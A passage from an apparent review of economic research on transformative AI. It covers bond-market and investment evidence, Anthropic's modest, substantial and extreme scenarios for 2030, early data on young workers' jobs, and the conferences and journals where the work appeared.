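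The Journal's 16 participants are too few and too carefully chosen to represent the profession, but their answers show that prominent economists disagree even about the present, when AI's capabilities are not in doubt. This disagreement fits Karger and colleagues' conclusion better than Cunningham's.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more informative than answers to a questionnaire. In a standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

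$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income, which pushes rates up. People who may not be alive to spend their savings want to save less, which also pushes rates up. With $\rho$ at 1 percent, $\gamma$ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent when growth is 2 percent, and 11 percent when growth is 10 percent.

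Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, applied this reasoning to bonds that mature in 30 to 50 years. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information.) Real rates on these bonds were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They formalized the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

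The test is better at detecting confidence than at detecting a modest probability. Suppose that growth stays at 2 percent for ten years and then may jump to 10 percent for the next 20. The same model gives these rates on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20 percent chance of a boom adds only 0.6 points to interest rates, because the bond is worth most to investors if no boom comes and they need the money. Budget deficits or a change in saving habits could easily hide an effect of that size. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a boom, but only weak evidence that they rule one out.

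In a narrower test, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how interest rates on US government bonds moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates fell, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. They should have risen if better AI had made a boom or a catastrophe seem more likely. In the illustration above, a fall of that size would mean that the chance of a boom dropped by three to four percentage points with each release.

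*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the fall as robust but puzzling. The direct interpretation is that the releases disappointed investors, who then expected less growth. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether this fully explains the fall. The study covers only 17 releases, and falls of that size would add up to almost two percentage points, which is a lot to attribute to AI news. Investors might also buy safe bonds because they think AI has made their jobs or other investments riskier.

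The theory may fail when the gains are unequal. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model with different kinds of households, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, according to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). But in an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that competition to build up wealth before AI arrives would raise interest rates. Whether rates rise or fall thus depends on how people expect AI to change their own position.

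Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can also take different forms. If AI mainly supplied more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them later. But if it supplied something new and valuable, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, they might save more today to afford it.

### What share prices and investment imply

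Share prices offer another test. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) predicts that if investors expected beneficial AGI, owners of AI and suppliers of its inputs would rise in value, while companies that AI could replace would fall. If investors expected a deadly AGI, factories and other productive assets would lose value. But an AI company's share price could also be high because investors expect AI to be an ordinary but very profitable technology.

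Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter instead start from what technology companies spend. According to Windfall Trust, they expect investment by the five largest data center operators to rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. They assume that companies keep building until another data center would earn no profit, and calculate that the AI sector's productivity must increase by about 170 percent to justify the spending.

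In their moderate scenario, this adds about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's estimate. Their highest figure, 58 points, requires further productivity booms in both 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. Average growth in the model rises from 2 to 7 percent, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a point. If that is right, a boom could be coming with little effect on bond prices.

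The calculation shows what companies must believe for their spending to make sense, and those beliefs may be wrong. A company might also build too much because it fears losing the market to a rival. The lower estimate is more useful because it follows from spending plans without assuming additional booms.

### What would settle the question

A better survey would specify what share of tasks machines can do. It could ask respondents to forecast economic growth five and ten years after machines can do 50, 90, 99 and 100 percent of tasks, at half the cost of a worker and with enough chips and robots to replace most of the workforce. Similar answers from economists and AI researchers at each level would support Cunningham's claim that they disagree about AI. If their answers still differed at 100 percent, they would be disagreeing about economics. Showing the historical charts to a random half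 of respondents would measure how much the charts affect the answers.

Some existing forecasts will soon be testable. Karger and colleagues also asked about US growth during 2026 and the leading AI company's revenue at the end of the year. Accuracy on these questions would help to show whose near-term judgment to trust, but would be little guide to whose forecasts for 2050 are right. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions whose predictions economists can already test.

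The most useful evidence would come from a period when AI was clearly capable and its use was easy to measure. If AI reached the abilities in the rapid scenario but assisted with only 10 percent of work hours, slow adoption would explain weak growth. If it assisted with most work and productivity still grew by 2 percent a year, weak links would explain it better. If growth kept rising as machines took over more tasks, including building other machines, economists would have reason to abandon the historical growth rates that most of them now rely on.

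## Scenarios to 2030 and the evidence from jobs so far

Economists who forecast modest gains from AI and those who model explosive growth usually work with different models, so it is hard to tell which assumptions they disagree on. In September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published a single model that can produce either very small or very large effects in the United States by 2030. They describe three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme change) without assigning probabilities to them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an online version of the model in which anyone can change the assumptions.

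The publisher is the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the institute's head is Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and that the company takes no position on which future is more likely. The company has a stake in the results, and some of the inputs come from records of how people use its product Claude. But the equations are public, so readers can check whether the results follow from the inputs.

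### Five inputs

| Input | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

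All three scenarios start in mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the work on them. The 14 percent comes from Claude records. The 10 percent is a judgment based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. It is lower than the survey figure because those firms use AI for only some of their work.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and 4, 12 or 30 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario. The two inputs affect the results only through this share. If AI could affect half of all tasks but people used it for 8 percent of that work, the share would be 4 percent, as in the modest scenario. Very capable AI could therefore have modest effects if firms are slow to adopt it.

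The approximate gain in TFP is

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

where 0.6 is the labor share, $m$ is the share of tasks affected, $d$ is diffusion and $a$ is the gain per task in logarithms. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The method is the one Acemoglu used, and the modest scenario's gain of 0.7 percent matches his estimate, although he expected it to take a decade.

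GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable. In the substantial scenario the economy has 14 percent more capital in 2030 than it would without AI, and this accounts for about 5 of the 8.3 percentage points added to GDP.

The last two inputs mainly affect who receives the gain. Workers keep the income from a task when AI helps them do it, but all of that income goes to the owners of capital when AI does the task alone, even if the cost saving is small. New tasks return some of that income to workers.

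### How displaced workers become unemployed

The model divides occupations into two groups. AI affects only the tasks in cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of workers. The other group includes construction workers, drivers and care assistants, and demand for their work grows as AI makes the economy richer. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so a 1 percent rise in output raises demand for electricians by 1 percent, while a 1 percent rise in their wage lowers it by half a percent.

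Some cognitive workers therefore have to change occupation. Few would lose their jobs if their wages fell immediately to the level at which firms would keep them all, but in the model, wages close only half the gap to that level in a year. Firms first stop replacing people who leave, then lay people off if that is not enough.

Workers who lose their jobs can look for work in either group, but they are at a disadvantage outside their own. Korinek and his co-authors estimate from past job changes that a month of searching in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as a month in one's own. They keep that figure in the modest scenario but lower it to 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that switching will be harder when many people try it at once. The lower figures are assumptions, since AI has not yet displaced enough workers to measure them.

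### Three versions of 2030

The table shows the results for the start of 2030. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI, which grows by 2 percent a year.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
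| Average wage | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the research agenda's threshold for transformative AI, which is TFP growth at least three times the usual rate. But even the substantial scenario's growth of 5.4 percent would exceed the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7 percent in 1999.

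In the extreme scenario, the total income of all workers combined is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Anthropic calculates that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' lost income. The economy could afford this transfer, but the model includes no mechanism that would bring it about.

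Average wages rise in all three scenarios, unlike in Korinek and Suh's scenarios for AGI, where they collapse. This is partly because much of the economy's work remains beyond AI's abilities, and partly because investors can expand capital fairly easily. If they could expand it only a third as easily, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher.

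The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust, so low unemployment would not prove that cognitive workers were doing well. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would earn 42 percent less than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. With very rigid wages, they would earn 3 percent more and 24 percent would be unemployed.

A moderate amount of AI could also hurt workers badly. In one hypothetical case, AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one. It creates no new tasks, and capital is hard to expand. GDP would be 7.2 percent higher, but total labor income would fall by 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

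### Why faster research adds little by 2030

AI speeds up research in this model only by making the economy richer. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so when GDP is 32 percent higher, the research budget is too. In the extreme scenario, this raises the yearly growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent. If the larger budget lasted, technology would end up about 10 percent more advanced than without AI, but most of that gain would take decades, and by 2030 it is 0.6 percent.

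The model also leaves out the feedback loop that worries people who expect an intelligence explosion. New ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI or automate more tasks, so any improvement that AI makes to itself has to be included in the assumed gain per task. Korinek and his colleagues call the small effect here a likely lower bound, and Korinek also co-wrote the network model in which such feedback makes growth explode. The result is about bigger research budgets and gives little reason to doubt the explosion models.

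### What the model leaves out

The scenarios' largest omission is probably robotics. In the extreme scenario, wages in physical and care work rise by a third because AI cannot do those jobs and demand for them grows. Capable robots would reduce or remove that gain and leave displaced office workers with fewer jobs to move into. Largely for this reason, Anthropic does not extend the scenarios beyond 2030.

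The model also leaves out the effect of lost jobs on spending. In a real downturn, people who lose their jobs buy less, so other businesses sell less and may cut jobs too. Unemployment in the extreme scenario could therefore exceed 12 percent. Individual losses could be larger as well, because the model assumes that a displaced manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day.

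Korinek and his co-authors also exclude catastrophic risks, financial crises and political reactions. Other omissions could make the scenarios too pessimistic. For example, they hold the productivity of older machines constant, although improvements in those machines could raise growth and help sustain the labor share.

### What US adults expect

Anthropic had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to see which scenario the public's expectations resemble. Twenty-four percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a professional. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40 percent said it would never make one.

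The typical respondent expected AI to master six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of what it could do. The median respondent also expected a worker displaced by AI to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

Korinek and his co-authors then ran the model on responses from the 3,259 people who answered every question needed for 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent.

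Respondents did not make those economic forecasts themselves, and two details weaken the match. The productivity question asked how much time *today's* AI saves on a suitable task, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030. The list of eight tasks may also exaggerate what people expect. When asked about their own jobs, cognitive workers said AI would be able to do a median of 27 percent of their working hours by 2030, compared with the 71 percent implied by their answers about the list. At 27 percent, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in even the modest scenario. In Karger and colleagues' survey, members of the public forecast growth directly and expected it to be much slower, even in the late 2040s.

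### Young workers in the United States

Headline job figures do not yet show which scenario is under way. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro 2026) reports that the US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. All three scenarios start close to the November rate. The unemployment rate is also less informative than it used to be. According to *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg 2026), the economy may now need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, so weak hiring need not raise it.

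More detailed data show that employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

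Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. Firms hired fewer young people in exposed jobs but did not lay off more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Base pay has hardly responded. If that continued, the model would predict more unemployment and smaller wage cuts.

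The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent after adjusting for changes at individual firms. The August 2026 revision emphasises the unadjusted gap, which was 15 percent in the July 2025 data. The unadjusted gap therefore grew by four percentage points in about a year. Comparing the revision's main figure with the original 13 percent gives six points, but that mixes the two measures.

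AI may not have caused the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to it. Their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for how many workers have degrees. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

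Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are good at the knowledge people learn from books. They also find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree. Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation, because allowing for them barely changes the result and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They present the findings as early warning signs, not as a measurement of AI's effect.

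Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same trouble in the government's household survey. Recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high for the season and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

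### Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not

If AI were causing firms to hire fewer young people, the decline should be largest at the firms that use AI most. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, accounting and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use them, before and after the tools appeared.

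Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. But at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new kinds of task, such as checking AI output. Among users generally, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

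Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found something similar in France. Their October 2026 paper, *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

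These results count against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring juniors, but AI may still reduce junior hiring in other ways. A firm might hire fewer juniors because it expects to adopt AI soon, or because a competitor that already uses AI has taken some of its customers. A comparison between firms would miss both effects. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own.

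### Which scenario do these numbers fit?

People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would equal only about 1 percent of the jobs in the sample. In the model, the loss of cognitive jobs by mid-2026 is below 1 percent in all three scenarios, so the jobs data fit each of them.

Firms have cut hiring instead of laying people off, but this does not help to choose between the scenarios either. In the model, about 7 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal year, so firms that want to shrink more slowly than that can leave positions empty. Most of the burden then falls on people looking for a first job. Only the extreme scenario requires cuts fast enough to force widespread layoffs.

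### What to watch by the end of 2028

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. The table gives rough values for 2028, calculated from the model's equations and its results for 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, start of 2028 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Share of all work done with AI, end of 2028 | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| Average yearly GDP growth, mid-2026 to end of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 7% |
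| Change in cognitive employment, mid-2026 to end of 2028 | −0.3% | −2% | −10% |

The scenarios should differ first in AI use, but that is the hardest to measure. The starting figure of 1.4 percent combines one company's usage records with a judgment about a survey of firms, so its error could be as large as the early differences between scenarios. Researchers would need to track the same measure over time, preferably with data from several AI companies.

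Economists could identify the extreme scenario from GDP, because no ordinary boom produces average growth of 7 percent. GDP would be much less useful for distinguishing modest from substantial change. A mild recession could cancel out the 1.3-point difference in growth, and heavy spending on data centers could add as much without AI having made anyone more productive.

Relative wages may be a better guide. By 2030, pay in other occupations rises relative to pay in cognitive ones by about half in the extreme scenario, 6 percent in the substantial one and less than 1 percent in the modest one. If electricians' pay began to rise faster than accountants' while office employment fell, that would be strong evidence of more than modest change. A gap that stayed limited to workers in their early twenties would favor the modest scenario, while one that spread to experienced workers, especially through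 layoffs, would favor the extreme one.

Governments would have little time to act on a clear signal. In the extreme scenario, GDP exceeds its level without AI by about 16 percent at the end of 2028 and by 32 percent a year later, when unemployment reaches 12 percent.

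## Workshops, journals and funding

Economists will interpret such signals better if many of them already study TAI. Between 2024 and 2026, research on TAI gained a series of workshops, an NBER volume and several large funders. It has made less progress in the leading journals. A fairly small group of people organises the main meetings and edits the volumes, and some of these people also work with AI companies.

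### Three workshops in 2024

The series began in March 2024 with a Workshop on the Economics of Transformative AI at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Its clearest result is the research agenda with the nine Grand Challenges. In the agenda's November 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank the workshop's participants for their suggestions. They also thank two research assistants, Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, who have both written influential papers on TAI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, paid for the work.

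In June 2024 the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held a workshop in Washington on how societies might handle a technology as important as electricity or the steam engine. The methods RAND (2025) describes in the proceedings include backcasting, in which participants start from an imagined future and work backward to the decisions that could lead there. Backcasting suits a subject with no historical data, but it can't show how likely the imagined future is.

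Threshold 2030, a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, hosted it with Metaculus. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, funded it. Participants came from universities, the United Nations, the OECD and companies such as OpenAI and Google. They considered three scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from better chatbots to AI that outperforms people at all cognitive work.

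Participants' accounts of the most advanced scenario included 40 percent unemployment and a universal basic income, but their forecasts for 2030 were only 9 percent fewer programmers, 6 percent more physicians and a stable labor share. The accounts and forecasts are compatible because the forecasts did not assume any of the scenarios, and participants may have doubted that the most advanced one would arrive by 2030. Karger and colleagues' later survey avoided this ambiguity by asking for economic forecasts under each scenario. The Boston participants also wrote more than 80 questions for future forecasters, and the organisers concluded that hardly anyone was studying specific economic policies for AI.

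### The NBER conference and its volume

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek organised the NBER conference, held at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025. According to NBER's programme, each paper had 20 minutes for presentation, 10 for a discussant and 20 for questions. Brynjolfsson had asked the authors to suspend disbelief and assume that TAI existed. The University of Chicago Press published the resulting sixteen studies in 2026 as *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

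| Part | Authors | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations | Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb; Benjamin Jones; Coyle and Poquiz | The value of abundant expertise, limits on research, measurement |
| II. Markets and organisations | Athey and Scott Morton; Hadfield and Koh; Shahidi and colleagues; Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs | Market power, AI agents, the future of firms |
| III. Labor and welfare | Manning and Aguirre; Restrepo; Stevenson; Ludwig and colleagues | Displaced workers, wages, meaning, help with personal decisions |
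| IV. Knowledge and systemic risk | Brynjolfsson and Hitzig; Mullainathan and Rambachan; Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | Central planning, scientific methods, the supply of information |
| V. Policy | Korinek and Lockwood; Charles Jones | Taxation, spending on AI safety |

Several chapters examine whether familiar economic ideas would still hold under TAI. Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the local knowledge that markets use. According to the introduction by Agrawal and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig counter that if AI can extract such knowledge and process it centrally, planning could become more efficient than markets, and power could become more concentrated. Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything in the market involves costly searching and bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues consider what would happen to firms if AI agents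 nearly eliminated those costs.

Other chapters are closer to current policy. Manning and Aguirre find that many US workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI are well placed to adapt, but that 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are not. Korinek and Lockwood consider how governments could replace taxes on wages, first with taxes on consumption and later with taxes on AI systems. In their model, the best tax rate on AI depends on how patient people are and not on how productive the AI is. NBER rules forbid policy recommendations, so these chapters analyse options without endorsing any.

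TAI has attracted economists known for other work. The authors include Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, and Scott Morton, a former chief economist at the US government's antitrust division. Their participation is limited evidence that the profession would readily accept the results, because the organisers chose the premise and each also co-wrote a chapter. According to the web page for Restrepo's chapter, the draft might not have gone through the NBER's formal review.

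### A discussant's case for delay

The discussants often accepted the premise but doubted the authors' conclusions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model implies that AI displaces routine workers, but Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the data on this mixed. Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto, who commented on Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's chapter about AI agents, disagreed most sharply about timing.

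Hadfield and Koh imagine telling an agent to open an online store with $100,000 and turn the money into $1 million without further help. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, agrees that agents are real and improving quickly, but argues that for years they will affect the economy much less than they could, because the most valuable uses require firms and governments to reorganise. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but a firm that lets an agent bargain with suppliers needs new rules about who may commit it to a contract.

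Bryan lists five things that must go right, in order of difficulty:

1. People can explain to the agent what they want.
2. The agent actually tries to do it.
3. The plan still works once other people and other agents respond to it.
4. The agent gets the information and help it needs.
5. Business partners, customers and regulators allow it to act.

He grants the first two for the sake of argument, so his objection would stand even if agents were perfectly capable and obedient. In one of his examples, a car manufacturer uses an agent to buy a new part. Employees might hide how much the part would improve productivity, and managers whose careers depend on the decision would try to influence the agent. The agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than any person could understand, but it is unclear who would sign it or be liable for it.

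Bryan compares this with farming in 1885. A farmer could easily have predicted electric light in the kitchen and a faster trip to market by car. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, and thirty years later many farms still had neither. Tractors needed new plows, adjustable wheels, mechanics, larger farms and silos for bigger harvests. Rural electricity needed new lenders, national standards and new tools.

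New firms weaken the comparison somewhat. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue that abundant AI would let any startup use expertise that only large companies can afford today, and a startup has no old procedures to change. But startups would still deal with the same courts, regulators and customers, so they would probably shorten the delay without removing it. Bryan recommends starting to change the rules now, for example by requiring a legal link between each AI agent and its owner.

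### From research meetings to policy exercises

The next large event, on December 11, 2025, had a wider range of speakers. Brynjolfsson's lab used it to launch *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), a collection of essays on TAI for policymakers and general readers. Its 21 contributions include essays by the economists Ioana Marinescu and David Autor, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Avital Balwit of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar, and the investor Steve Jurvetson. At least six contributions have authors who also wrote a study or comment for the NBER volume, so the two projects are not independent signs of interest.

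Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* summarises the view of Gabriel Unger, a contributor to the volume, that the discussion of transformative AI is far too limited for what is at stake.

The NBER returned to Stanford in May 2026 for a conference on a narrower subject, AI and economic measurement, organised by Brynjolfsson and Karen Dynan of Harvard. The call for papers, *AI and Economic Measurement*, invited both theory and early empirical work. Papers did not have to assume that TAI existed. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, a leading specialist journal, was a partner.

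Dynan also helped to bring AI into a debate about fiscal policy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) wrote *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* for a June 2026 conference on the future of US public finances. The conference's hosts included two research centres at the Brookings Institution, one of them run jointly with the Urban Institute. The conference is better evidence that interest is spreading than another meeting devoted to TAI would be, since people went there to discuss taxes and public debt.

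The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, has focused on policy exercises. In mid-2026 it brought more than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy to the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. According to its *Brief #13*, they had to imagine a 2030 in which economic growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8 to 14 percent, even among college-educated workers. Participants predicted more unrest, lower birth rates and retraining programmes that fell short. The trust also planned a workshop with the Bank of Korea for July 8.

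On July 29 and 30 it held another Washington workshop with Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. About a third of the 46 participants came from industry, and most of the others came from unions and civil society organisations. They compared a slow scenario, in which people lose working hours and steady earnings, with a fast one, in which jobs disappear before new ones appear. Their task was to find policies worth starting in 2026 in either case.

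Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports how participants voted in small groups. In discussions about the United States, they favoured taxing wealth created by AI, extending collective bargaining, expanding unemployment insurance and providing more public services that do not depend on having a job. In the global discussions, they favoured open AI models trained on local data and worker protections in government purchasing.

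Participants disagreed about whether governments could pass laws in advance that would automatically raise benefits when unemployment reached a set level. Some thought this sensible, while others pointed out that governments have usually built such systems only after a crisis. US participants wanted more training in both futures, but many in the global group thought it would help mainly in the slow one. Many participants worried that none of the proposals was large enough for the fast future. Unlike the NBER conference, this workshop tested political support more than economic reasoning, so it is better evidence of interest among unions and advocates than among economists.

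Much of the work presented at general conferences on the economics of AI still concerns existing systems. The programme of the *Economics of AI Conference* (2026) at IESE, a Spanish business school, included papers on AI-generated misinformation, machine translation on Wikipedia and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, as well as one on AI safety and competition. Chicago Booth's *AI and Economics (AIE) Summer Conference 2026* (2026) opened with a study that uses patents to measure how technology displaces workers. Research of this kind can draw on real data, which are not available for full automation.

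### Where the papers appeared

Publishing in a leading general journal matters a great deal for economists' careers, so it is a stricter test of acceptance than a conference. Economists usually count five such journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*.

| Work | First circulated | Outlet |
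|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek, survey of growth theory | By 2021 | *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026 |
| Charles Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | 2023 | *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024 |
| Korinek and Suh, scenarios for AGI | March 2024 | NBER working paper |
| Acemoglu, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | 2024 | *Economic Policy*, 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, research agenda | November 2024 | *Communications of the ACM*, November 2026 |
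| Charles Jones, spending on AI safety | By March 2025 | NBER volume, 2026 |
| Restrepo, growth and wages with AGI | July 2025 | NBER volume, 2026 |
| Jones and Tonetti, weak links | By March 2026 | Working paper |
| Davidson and colleagues, automated AI research | 2026 | Working paper |

None of these works appeared in any of the five journals. *The A.I. Dilemma* came closest, appearing in a sister journal of the *American Economic Review* that publishes short papers. But Jones assumes that AI raises growth, without modeling how machines take over work. The *Annual Review* commissions surveys of existing research. *Communications of the ACM* is a computing society's magazine, so the agenda's final version addresses computer scientists at least as much as economists.

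The leading journals do not reject the idea of full automation itself. In 2018 the *American Economic Review* published a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which machines could end up doing every task in the long run, although the paper is mainly about economies where people keep finding new tasks. The *Journal of Political Economy* has published a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI agents do knowledge work on their own. Korinek and Suh give scenarios with dates for full automation, which neither of these papers does.

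Ordinary delay could explain why the newer models are missing from journals. In April 2026, about two years after Korinek and Suh first circulated their paper, the bibliographic index IDEAS listed no journal version. Other automation papers in the index also took a long time to be published. David Hémous and Morten Olsen circulated a model of automation and inequality in 2014 and published it in 2022. Bloom and colleagues' study of whether ideas are getting harder to find took from 2017 to 2020. The fastest, a paper on automation and inequality by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, took from 2021 to 2022. Journals eventually accepted all of these papers, so the comparison shows that a two-year wait is normal but not that Korinek and Suh's paper will be accepted.

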